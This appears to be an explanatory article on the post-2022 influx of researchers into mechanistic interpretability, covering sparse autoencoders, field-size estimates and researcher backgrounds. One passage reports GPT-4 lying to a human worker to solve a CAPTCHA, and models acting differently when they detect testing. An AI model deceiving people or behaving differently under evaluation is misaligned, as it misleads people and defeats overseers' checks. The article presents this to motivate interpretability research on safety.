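# The influx of researchers into mechanistic interpretability after 2022

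## Mechanistic interpretability in 2022 and how a sparse autoencoder works

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Some researchers reserve the term for attempts to reverse-engineer a network completely. In 2022 a few small teams did most of this work, largely because they were worried about advanced AI. Students, researchers from other disciplines and independent researchers then joined the field, and much of the growth centred on one method, the sparse autoencoder. In a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin guessed that the number of people working on the subject had grown from a handful five years earlier to perhaps hundreds.

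The influx is a test case for how fast machine learning researchers can take up an AI safety problem that needs more people. The answer depends partly on how soon the newcomers, meaning people whose first work in the field appeared after 2022, produced useful research, and on what they added to what the founding teams already knew. It also depends on whether the work stayed aimed at safety, since a field can grow quickly and still drift away from the problem that justified the growth.

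### The field in 2022

The line of work goes back to a group around Chris Olah, then at OpenAI. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying a network one small part at a time, as early microscopists studied tissue. They spent thousands of hours on individual neurons in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They then made three claims, which they labelled speculative: that networks contain understandable features, that the connections between features form readable circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Their most careful case, for which they offered seven kinds of evidence, was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at its own angle. As one kind of evidence, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how it worked, and the result behaved much like the original.

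Olah later moved to the AI company Anthropic, where Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) applied the approach to transformers, the type of network behind language models, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. One of their findings was the induction head, a circuit in which two components in different layers work together to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that came after it will follow again. The team found this circuit in models with only two layers, and researchers later saw the same behaviour in models with 13 billion parameters, so people could sometimes learn about large models by studying small ones.

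By November 2022, at least five organisations were working on mechanistic interpretability. Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* listed Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and Conjecture itself, a London AI safety company, along with a number of academics and independent researchers. Most of the work happened outside universities, which is unusual for a science. The same post described poor tools as a strong barrier to entry. Standard machine learning software made it easy to run a model but awkward to inspect its internals.

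The teams were small. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) estimates that the whole field had perhaps 50 full-time positions in April 2024, 17 of them at Anthropic. Anthropic's interpretability group had hired ten people in 2023, so unless people had left, it had seven or fewer members at the end of 2022. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that all technical AI safety research had about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022.

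Safety-minded people were drawn to the subject because an honest model and a model that is good at telling examiners what they want to hear can produce the same text, which makes outputs a weak basis for judging a system. In a 2023 talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda illustrated this with an evaluation in which GPT-4, needing a human to solve a CAPTCHA, lied to the worker it had approached. He then asked his audience to imagine a laboratory whose human-level system passes every test anyone can think of. More tests of the same kind would not settle whether to release it, because a sufficiently capable deceptive model would pass those too. Two years later, in the 80,000 Hours interview, he added that models were already good at detecting when they were being tested and sometimes acted differently when they did.

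Anthropic's researchers more ambitiously hoped to list every feature in a model, which would let them make claims about all of its features, including ones nobody had thought to look for. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argued that researchers should not hope to find that a model has no deception features, because a model that understands the world has to represent deception somehow. They could more realistically hope to show that the deception features play no part in certain circuits. Even that would require a complete list of features, and by 2022 the researchers had a fairly clear idea of why they could not write one.

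### Features and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by learned weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and outputs a new list. The list that a layer produces for a given input is its activation, and each position in the list is a neuron. Anyone with a copy of the model can print out every number, but nobody knows in advance what the numbers mean.

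A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a dog's head here". The simplest arrangement would give each feature its own neuron. InceptionV1 has many neurons like that, but it also has one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked that it was not detecting some subtle quality that cats and cars share. They called such neurons polysemantic and pointed out that these neurons make circuits much harder to analyze. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations between meanings.

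Most researchers therefore look for features in directions rather than only in single neurons. An activation with 500 numbers is a point in a space of 500 dimensions, and a feature corresponds to a direction, or arrow, in that space, which may involve many neurons. The classic evidence comes from the lists of numbers that language software assigns to words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". On this view, when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their arrows, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

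At most 500 arrows can be at right angles to one another in 500 dimensions. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the arrows overlap a little. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, its overlapping neighbours look slightly active too. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together. Sparsity seems plausible in language. Elhage and colleagues noted that language models have learned about people as obscure as some of the paper's own authors, whose names presumably make up far less than one in a million words of text.

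They tested the idea on networks small enough to inspect completely. The input was a list of made-up features, each of which was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to compress this list into fewer numbers and then rebuild it, with a final step called ReLU that replaces negative numbers with zero. When most features were active most of the time, the network kept only the most important ones, as many as it had dimensions. As the features grew sparser, it began to store extra ones at overlapping angles. Five equally important features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU step, the network stored no extra features, since a linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

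This shows that superposition can occur, and when. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real models, and Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that later work might well disprove the hypothesis. But if it holds even roughly, a list of a model's neurons is not a list of its features. Elhage and colleagues saw two basic solutions, which could also be combined. One was to build models without superposition, which would probably reduce performance. The other was to take a trained model and work out which directions its features occupy.

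### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

The second way out is sparse coding, an old mathematical problem that *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* describes as a game. One player secretly picks some directions, mixes a few of them at a time in random amounts, and gives only the resulting points to the other player, who has to work out the directions. In a real network the points are activations, and nobody knows the correct directions.

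A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to represent an activation x as a short list of features and rebuild x from that list.

The first half, the encoder, turns x into a code, the list f = ReLU(Ex + b), where E is a table of learned weights and b is a list of learned offsets. Each number in f is the value of one latent, a unit meant to represent one feature, and there are usually far more latents than numbers in x. ReLU sets every negative value to zero, so many latents are off.

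The second half, the decoder, computes the reconstruction x̂ = Df + c. Each column of D is a direction in the space of activations, one per latent, and c is another list of offsets. The reconstruction is the sum of these directions, each weighted by its latent's value in the code f, plus the offsets. The columns of D are the candidate features the researcher is looking for.

Training adjusts E, b, D and c to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many activations:

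loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of all latent activations, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. It pushes the code towards few active latents. The formula assumes that every column of D has length one. Otherwise training could shrink the latent activations and lengthen the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser. Anthropic later let the lengths vary and prevented this by multiplying each latent's activation in the penalty by the length of its column.

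Two dimensions are enough to work an example by hand. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, represent three colours in a plane by three arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart:

- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−0.5, 0.866)
- blue: (−0.5, −0.866)

Suppose these three arrows are both the decoder's columns and the encoder's rows, all offsets are zero, and λ = 0.1. The input is the activation x = (1, 0), which is pure red. The encoder takes the dot product of x with each arrow and gets 1 for red, −0.5 for green and −0.5 for blue. The two negative numbers are interference, and ReLU sets them to zero, so the code is (1, 0, 0). The reconstruction is 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 0), which equals x, so the squared error is zero and the loss is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

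Other codes for the same activation show what each term of the loss does.

| Code (red, green, blue) | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (2, 1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.95, 0, 0) | (0.95, 0) | 0.0025 | 0.095 | 0.0975 |

The code (2, 1, 1) rebuilds the activation perfectly, because equal amounts of the three arrows cancel out. Squared error alone therefore doesn't favour (1, 0, 0) over it, but the penalty does. Ivanitskiy and colleagues make the same point with a dark red and a medium salmon, which land on the same spot in the plane. The ambiguity disappears if we know that no colour uses more than two of the arrows. As a side effect of the penalty, the code with the lowest loss, shown in the last row, is slightly too small, because shrinking the code reduces the penalty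 by more than it increases the error. Researchers call this shrinkage, and several later SAEs were designed to remove it.

A harder input is red and green together, each at strength 1. The activation is (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.866) = (0.5, 0.866). The encoder returns 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and −1 for blue, so the code after ReLU is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right two features at half their true strength. The reconstruction is (0.25, 0.433), with a squared error of 0.25 and a loss of 0.35. The true code (1, 1, 0) would have given a loss of 0.2. Doubling the encoder's weights would fix this case, but it would turn pure red into (2, 0, 0), with a squared error of 1. Training has to compromise between the two cases. The compromise causes less error the more rarely features appear together, so the method relies on sparsity, as superposition does.

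Whether training would find the right directions was an open question in 2022. The first encouraging answer came that December, in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. They generated artificial activations from twice as many known directions as there were dimensions, and trained an SAE on the result. They then found the learned direction most similar to each true direction and averaged the similarities. The SAE recovered the true directions almost completely, which mildly surprised them. It did this only when λ was neither too low nor too high, though the workable range spanned nearly a factor of ten, and it still worked with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. The results on activations from a small real language model were less clear, and looked different enough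 from the artificial case that the researchers called for more experiments before drawing conclusions.

On real models, a higher λ gives shorter codes that are easier to read but leave out more of what the model was using. Anthropic measured this trade-off on one layer of a small four-layer transformer, using SAEs with 131,072 latents. With λ at 2, about 82 latents were active at a time, and the model kept roughly 96% of its predictive performance (by Anthropic's measure) when the reconstruction replaced the real activation. With λ at 10, only about 9 latents were active and the figure fell to 84%.

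### Probes and steering

Two simpler tools often come up in arguments about SAEs. One is the probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect a chosen property. To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher collects activations from prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, then fits a classifier, for example a linear regression, to separate the two groups. Probes are older than mechanistic interpretability. They require labels and detect only properties the researcher thought to look for, whereas an SAE produces directions that nobody specified in advance.

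Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) mentions the hope of strengthening concepts such as honesty this way.

The colour example illustrates both probing and steering. A probe for green can multiply the activation by the green arrow and check whether the result is above zero. For pure red, (1, 0), the result is −0.5, so the probe doesn't detect green. Steering towards green adds the green arrow, which moves the activation to (0.5, 0.866) and raises the probe's result to 0.5. The direction for either tool can come from labelled examples or from a column of an SAE's decoder, so researchers can compare the two sources directly.

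### Why the method suited newcomers

An SAE needs a model's activations, which researchers can read from a downloadable model but not through a company's chatbot. By 2023 Nanda had released small models of his own and a software library, TransformerLens, for reading and editing their internals. These eased the shortage of tools that Conjecture had complained about.

A sparse autoencoder also needs no labelled data. A student can run the language model on any large body of text, record its activations, and train the autoencoder on them, without paying annotators or deciding beforehand which concepts matter.

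Training an SAE on a small language model takes modest compute, because the SAE has a single hidden layer and the language model itself doesn't need training. Still, the small-model runs that Anthropic reported used 200,000 training steps of 4,096 activations each, or about 800 million activations in all, and the compute required grows with the number of latents times the number of steps. Anthropic described training SAEs on larger models as computationally intensive, which left frontier work mostly to people at well-funded companies.

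The idea was also easy to copy. Conjecture's team published its work early and unpolished so that others could start building on it, though its code was proprietary. Other researchers rebuilt the artificial-data experiment and put their version online, as *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* describes. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai also replicated it.

Finally, every training run produces a final loss, so a newcomer could change one detail of the design, train again, and see within the same project whether the loss had gone down. Few other problems in the field gave such quick feedback. But as Anthropic explained in 2024, nobody had a gold standard for judging a set of latents, and the loss was a useful but imperfect proxy for whether they helped to explain the model. Researchers could get better at lowering the loss without understanding the model any better.

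## Counts of papers, workshop submissions and staff

Nobody keeps a register of people who work on mechanistic interpretability, so estimates of the influx start from counts of papers, workshop submissions and jobs. All of these rose steeply after 2022. But part of the rise had other causes, including the growth of machine learning as a whole and, by 2026, AI-written papers that took little effort to produce.

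### Submissions to the workshop

The field's own academic workshop first took place in July 2024, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna, so it has no figures for 2022. The announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, described the event as a lagging indicator of the subject's legitimacy in academia. Many researchers had probably joined the field before the first workshop.

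The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received over 140 submissions. Its website lists 93 accepted papers, so the organisers accepted about two in three.

The next edition was held at NeurIPS in December 2025. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno wrote in their proposal for a third edition, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, that the 2025 workshop had attracted over 600 attendees. In 2024, anyone with an ICML workshop ticket could attend. If the 2025 workshop was equally open, the 600 included many people who were curious about the subject but did no research on it.

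Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI wrote in online posts that the third edition, at ICML in Seoul in July 2026, received about 800 submissions, of which the organisers accepted roughly 24% for presentation in person. The workshop's programme chairs wrote separately that submissions had more than doubled since the previous edition, at NeurIPS seven months earlier. If both statements are right, the NeurIPS edition received fewer than 400.

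On these figures, submissions grew between five and six times in two years, while accepted papers roughly doubled, from 93 in 2024 to about 190 (24% of 800). Venue space limits how many papers organisers can accept, so the number accepted is a poor guide to how much good work people submitted.

The rules of entry also loosened. In 2024 the organisers excluded work that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. Their 2026 call for papers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026), invited papers already accepted by the main ICML conference, along with papers under review at NeurIPS. An author could therefore resubmit an accepted ICML paper with almost no extra work. All three editions allowed papers under review elsewhere, as a 2025 notice confirms for NeurIPS (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025), so that rule can't explain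 the growth. It isn't clear how many of the 800 were already ICML papers. Adding workshop papers to conference papers to get a total for the field could therefore count some papers twice.

### Growth at the host conference

ICML itself grew fast over the same period. It received 12,107 submissions in 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *International Conference on Machine Learning*. ICML (2026) reported 24,661 for 2026, about twice as many. Attendance rose from 9,095 in 2024 to 20,456 in person and 2,333 online in 2026, when in-person registration sold out for the first time.

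The two workshops held at ICML offer the fairest comparison, since they shared a host conference and season. ICML accepted about 2,600 main-conference papers in 2024 and 6,552 in 2026, about two and a half times as many. The acceptance rate fell from about 30% to 27%, which implies that submissions grew a little under threefold. The workshop's submissions grew about twice as fast as the conference's. If the workshop had only kept pace with ICML, it would have received around 400 submissions in 2026, so the conference's growth does not explain the other 400.

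The growth in submissions in 2026 wasn't specific to mechanistic interpretability. The workshop's submissions more than doubled between its NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2026 editions, but submissions to ICML itself also doubled between 2025 and 2026. Interest in holding workshops rose too. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette (2026) reported 247 proposals for 44 places, up from about 150 proposals the year before. At least 60 of the 247 had some variation of "agentic AI" in the title.

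### AI-written submissions

One likely cause is that AI had made papers much quicker to write. The workshop's programme chairs said that the 2026 edition felt quite different from the first two, and that a noticeable share of the submissions resembled "AI slop", meaning careless machine-written text. Between them they read hundreds of abstracts and, although they are specialists, often read one three times without working out what it claimed. They rejected the clearest cases before review, but others got through, and reviewers complained about losing time on them.

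Poor AI-written papers probably don't account for all of the growth in submissions since 2025, let alone since 2024. If a fifth of the 800 submissions in 2026 were worthless, the remaining 640 would still be more than four times the 2024 figure. Bringing the 2026 total down to the 2025 level would mean discarding more than half of the submissions, which seems well beyond the "noticeable share" that the chairs described.

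The 2026 figure has a more serious problem as a measure of the number of researchers. A competent researcher who uses AI to run experiments and draft text may submit three sound papers where she would once have submitted one, so submissions can rise without any increase in researchers. The 2024 and 2025 figures are less affected because the tools were weaker, and they still imply that submissions may have more than doubled between the first two editions.

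### Papers that carry the label

Conference papers have been through peer review, which filters out some of the noise. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) collected 80,814 papers accepted to the main programmes of five leading AI conferences, including ICML and NeurIPS, between 2017 and 2025. They used software to extract topics from the titles and author-supplied keywords, merged different wordings of the same topic, and counted papers per topic and year.

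| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers labelled "mechanistic interpretability" | 13 | 27 | 100 |
| All accepted papers | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 |
| Share | 0.11% | 0.19% | 0.51% |

The labelled papers increased nearly eightfold in two years, while the total rose by 63%, so general growth explains only a small part of the rise. The series stops in 2025, so the 2026 surge in AI-assisted papers doesn't affect it. These five conferences don't seem to have expanded unusually fast either. Their total rose by about 28% a year, close to the 25% a year that *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026) estimates for computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv between 2023 and 2025. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, or about 18% a year.

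Even so, mechanistic interpretability remained a small topic, accounting for one accepted paper in 200. It ranks ninth among the ten young topics that Khanbayov and Kurban list as growing especially fast from 2024 to 2025, behind subjects such as video generation, language model agents and reasoning. Papers on reasoning rose from 47 to 216 over the same period. Papers under the older, broader label "interpretability" had also grown to 4.4 times their 2022 level. Some of the newcomers may therefore have been part of a general movement towards studying language models, and would have taken up some part of the subject even if nobody had recruited them for safety reasons.

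A count by label also depends on what authors call their work. It misses a paper that traces a circuit but never uses the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", and it includes an older line of research as soon as its authors adopt the name. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) ran into this problem in *Unboxing the Black Box* when they searched databases of academic literature. In Web of Science, a large index of journals and proceedings, the phrase returned 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024, a nearly eightfold increase. Over the same years, publications on "explainable artificial intelligence", the much larger field of explaining AI systems' decisions by any method, roughly doubled from 934 to 1,963.

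The figure of 3 for 2022 is far below the amount of work being done. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out that much of the research appeared on blogs and forums, which the databases don't index, and that some researchers in the area may not know the term. Several founding papers appeared on their teams' own websites. When such teams or forum posters start submitting to conferences, the count rises even if nobody new has joined the field. An eightfold rise from 3 therefore overstates the influx, though nobody can say by how much without reading the authors' earlier work.

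Searches can also return too many papers. In PubMed, a medical database, most of the results for the phrase concerned mechanistic explanations in medicine, such as models of brain tumours, not neural networks. A broad definition can also raise the count. *Mechanist* (2026), a project to build an AI system that does interpretability research, assembled approximately 13,000 studies, including some research blogs, under a taxonomy of mechanistic interpretability. The five conferences had 140 labelled papers from 2023 to 2025. Both figures are defensible estimates of the literature's size, although the first is about ninety times the second. The growth rate within a single series is more reliable than the size of any series, provided the definition stays fixed.

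Sparse autoencoders are easier to search for, because the name is distinctive. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of their use on language models with a cutoff of 12 October 2026, started with 199 records and kept 138 studies, mostly from 2024 to 2026, after merging duplicates and checking relevance. This is a minimum, because the survey selected studies from leading venues and left out most work on images, biology and other kinds of data. The count suggests that a method with one encouraging result on artificial data at the end of 2022 had well over a hundred papers within four years. Those papers' share of the field is unknown, because nobody has counted work on other methods in the same way.

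### Staff at safety organisations

Staff counts measure the number of researchers more directly than counts of papers or submissions do. Stephen McAleese's 2025 analysis of the AI safety field, the source of the estimate of 300 technical researchers in 2022, lists organisations with an estimated staff for each. He found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. By September 2025 he counted about 620 full-time equivalents in technical safety research, roughly double the 2022 estimate.

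He gave each organisation one label for its main subject. Ten carry the label "interpretability":

| Organisation | Founded | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 |
| Transluce | 2024 | 15 |
| David Bau's group | 2022 | 12 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's group | 2022 | 5 |
| Tilde | 2024 | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | 4 |
| Simplex | 2024 | 2 |
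| Decode Research | 2024 | 2 |

They add up to 122, about a fifth of the 620. Seven of the ten organisations, with 65 positions between them, did not exist at the end of 2022. That is perhaps the most solid sign of growth in these figures, since someone has to pay for each position. It doesn't mean that 65 new people entered the field, because experienced researchers also moved to the new organisations.

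McAleese gives each organisation a single label, which distorts the total. He counts all 40 people he lists at Anthropic towards interpretability, although the company also does other safety research and put its own interpretability staff at 17 in April 2024. He counts none of the 30 at Google DeepMind, which has an interpretability team, because he labelled the company "miscellaneous". He puts OpenAI's 15 under the safety of language models. Replacing Anthropic's 40 with the older figure of 17 would reduce the total to 99. Keeping the 40 and adding everyone at Google DeepMind would raise it to 152, which certainly overcounts those two companies. The interpretability label also covers more than mechanistic interpretability.

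The overall total may be slightly too high, because McAleese's table lists Apart Research, an organisation that runs short research events, twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. If the repeat is a mistake, the true total is at least 10 lower.

Readers raised a more basic objection in the comments. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, argued that McAleese had counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which left out a lot of academic work. He said his own centre had about 18 technical full-time equivalents, where the list had 10, and that many Chinese groups were missing. McAleese agreed that his method measured staff at safety organisations and used the result as a stand-in for the field. Leaving out academics matters a great deal for interpretability, because doctoral students in ordinary computer science departments don't appear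 on the list, no matter how many papers on circuits they write.

Anthropic estimated that the whole field had about 50 full-time positions in April 2024. The September 2025 estimate of 99 to 152 implies that paid positions doubled or tripled in seventeen months. McAleese's fitted curve for all technical safety staff rises by only 21% a year. The two interpretability estimates come from different people using different definitions, so the growth multiple is imprecise, but the difference in growth rates is large enough that interpretability very likely grew faster than the rest of technical safety.

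### How many people the counts imply

Most of the workshop authors must have worked elsewhere, because the 122 people on the staff list would each have had to lead six or seven papers to account for all 800 submissions in 2026. Even in 2024, the number of submissions was nearly three times Anthropic's estimate of the field's full-time positions, and papers usually have several authors. Rob Wiblin's guess of perhaps hundreds of people is therefore believable, and may be low if one includes students and part-time researchers.

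A more exact figure would require a list of distinct authors and the date of each one's first paper in the field. Submission counts include a productive researcher several times, and staff lists leave out students. Neither distinguishes newcomers from people who had already studied the internals of language models for years, when the work went by another name. Making that distinction requires looking at each researcher's background and earlier work.

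## Career histories: who the newcomers were and what let them in

Someone whose first paper on mechanistic interpretability came out in 2023 might have been a student starting a research career, an established physicist or machine learning researcher who had left another subject, or a specialist in language processing who had studied the insides of language models for years and had only just begun to use the name. Each adds one to a count of authors, but the student needs training before contributing much, while the established researcher brings skills and perhaps a whole group. The language specialist was already studying model internals, so she doesn't increase the number of people who do, though she may start to ask different questions.

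### Language researchers who took up the name

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, tried to work out why even experienced researchers kept asking what made some interpretability work "mechanistic". Both belong to the older community of language-processing researchers who study neural networks. They found four meanings in use:

- **Narrow technical:** research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, meaning the internal steps that turn an input into an output.
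- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights and activations.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community, which grew up around AI safety.
- **Broad cultural:** any research on interpreting AI systems, especially language models.

Work on induction heads, the circuits that continue a repeated sequence, counts as mechanistic interpretability under the narrow technical definition because it explains part of how the model reaches its prediction. Using a probe to find a property in the activations, without testing whether the model uses that property, counts only under the broad definition. Some researchers want a stricter rule, under which an explanation must cover the whole causal path from input to output. Most of the field's early work fails that test, including the work on induction heads, which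 doesn't explain how the model recognises that the text is repeating.

The cultural meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" depend on who wrote a paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by whether the lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic interpretability and AI alignment communities or through the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Two papers that use the same method on the same model can therefore be classified differently.

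They attribute the split to historical accident. Language researchers began publishing analyses of what neural networks had learned about grammar around 2016 and held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. The workshop quickly became one of the most popular at any ACL conference, and in 2020 ACL gave the subject its own track in the main programme. By then these researchers had worked on probes, attention patterns and individual neurons, and had argued at length about whether a correlation between an activation and a concept proves anything about how the model works.

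Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image networks. Most interpretability research on images at the time produced saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a decision, and he wanted a name that distinguished his work on circuits from them. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that the approach was new in computer vision. But when Olah's colleagues turned to language models in 2021, other people were already studying them with similar goals and methods. Machine learning researchers could easily have overlooked those people. Saphra had found that the leading computer vision conference was cited by more than three times as many ICML 2020 papers as any ACL (computational linguistics) conference.

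The people who followed Anthropic's work often came from outside natural language processing (NLP), and some from outside machine learning. Many had read arguments that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding them better could reduce it. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued that publishing would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed.

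Mechanistic interpretability researchers had trouble saying where their field began. In his 2022 guide, Neel Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He classed activation patching as mechanistic. This technique copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see what changes. He excluded ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model, although he credited the ROME paper with the patching technique. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that other researchers had applied patching to neural networks in 2020, two years before ROME.

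When the newer community began submitting to academic conferences, the language researchers complained publicly. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that a paper on controlling models through their representations had ignored about five years of work. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the season for reinventing probing again. Popular beginners' guides contributed to the problem by starting their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers could follow them carefully and never encounter the earlier literature.

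Many of the critics adopted the name anyway, and Saphra and Wiegreffe think money and students were a large part of the reason. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Student societies at elite universities discussed it and AI risk over free meals. Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech observed that people about to start a doctorate were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, so a professor who wanted good students had a reason to use the term. Using it also signalled that a researcher was following the livelier discussion.

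These incentives clearly existed, but Saphra and Wiegreffe didn't count how many people responded to them. Their evidence for the quarrel is mostly social media posts, and they tell the story from one side, although they consulted Nanda and Olah and credit the newer community with making the subject popular. Nobody knows how much of the eightfold rise in labelled conference papers came from language researchers who had adopted the name.

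The meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" has continued to broaden. By 2026 many safety researchers also used the term for any technique for examining a model's internals, and called the original aim of completely reverse-engineering a network "ambitious" interpretability.

### Three university groups

The Stanford researchers who work on causal abstraction came to be labeled mechanistic interpretability researchers without changing their subject. Atticus Geiger started a doctorate in linguistics there in 2019. At the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2020, he and two colleagues presented an analysis of how language models handle negation and relations between word meanings. Papers at the main machine learning conferences followed in 2021 and 2022.

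Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates its method with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the researcher thinks the network adds the first two numbers, stores the subtotal, and then adds the third. Given 1, 3 and 5, it returns 9. Given 4, 5 and 6, it returns 15, and the subtotal should be 9. The researcher copies the activation of the neurons that supposedly hold the subtotal from the second run into the first. If the guess is right, the network now adds 9 and 5 and returns 14. One success is only some evidence, so the researcher has to repeat the swap with many inputs. A network can give perfect answers and still fail the test if it computes them in some other way.

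This is a form of activation patching, and Geiger was using it in 2020. The Stanford post, which covers the group's papers up to 2022, presents it as a way of explaining AI models and mentions circuits only in an appendix, as one of several approaches the theory can accommodate. The first invited talk on Geiger's CV with "mechanistic interpretability" in its title was in May 2023, at an MIT conference on AI safety and mechanistic interpretability. That October he started a non-profit group called the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group with a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. In *Causal Abstraction* (2025), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues offered the theory as a foundation for all of mechanistic interpretability.

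The sequence fits Saphra and Wiegreffe's account of the incentives well, although it can't show that the grant caused the change of vocabulary. The grant also brought people into the field by paying for new remote internships, which Geiger's group offered to students in other countries.

David Bau changed careers several years too early to count as part of the influx. According to the CV on his website, he worked as a software engineer from 1993, first at Microsoft and for longest at Google, before starting a doctorate at MIT in 2015. He and his colleagues then developed a method, presented in *Network Dissection* (Bau, 2017), for measuring how closely single units in an image network match concepts that people recognise. They found that single units matched such concepts much better than random mixtures of units did, and described this as a first step in a longer research programme.

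Bau has followed that programme ever since. He and Belinkov helped to organise a course on interpreting networks at MIT in 2020, and he co-led the 2022 ROME paper, which moved his work from images to language models. He had spent about seven years on the subject by the time he became a professor at Northeastern University in 2022, the year that Stephen McAleese's 2025 list of safety organisations gives for the founding of his group. He then gained more students and collaborators, and from 2024 some of their papers used sparse autoencoders. In a 2025 interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he described his motive in terms of transparency and people's responsibility for the systems they make, rather than existential risk.

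Max Tegmark at MIT is the clearest case of an established scientist who changed subject. According to MIT's *Max Tegmark* page, he spent his first 25 years in research mainly on cosmology and quantum information. He now focuses mainly on the physics of intelligence, though he still takes part in a cosmology project. The Tegmark AI Safety Group names mechanistic interpretability as its main focus. Its early papers include two on grokking, the sudden improvement some networks show on new examples long after memorising their training data. Both appeared at a conference in spring 2023, so Tegmark's students must have done much of the work in 2022, just before the influx. Before that, the group had written software to discover formulas and hidden symmetries, so the change of subject was less abrupt than it sounds.

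Tegmark's motive was safety from the start. In *Max Tegmark*, a first-person profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he co-founded, he wrote that he would trust a superintelligence only if he could prove it was beneficial. His group therefore hopes to extract what a network has learned and rebuild it in a form that allows formal proofs, which goes well beyond finding features or circuits.

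Tegmark's move also brought in junior researchers, since once a professor has turned to a new subject, each year's students can start in it directly. His group's page lists four doctoral students and a master's student alongside him. In a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Progress Towards Quantitative AI Safety*, Lad (2024) studied the stages in which language models process text. Kantamneni, the master's student on the page, later wrote another master's thesis, *Towards AI Safety via Interpretability and Oversight*.

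### Students and independents

Most newcomers who did not already study language models seem to have been early in their careers. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe MATS, a fellowship that pairs junior researchers with mentors in AI safety, as a key point of entry for people from outside machine learning. Nanda took a similar route slightly earlier. According to Filan's (2023) introduction to an interview with him, Nanda graduated from Cambridge, did several research internships, worked under Olah at Anthropic, then left to do independent research and produce learning materials. Within a few years he had a team at Google DeepMind and was supervising MATS fellows.

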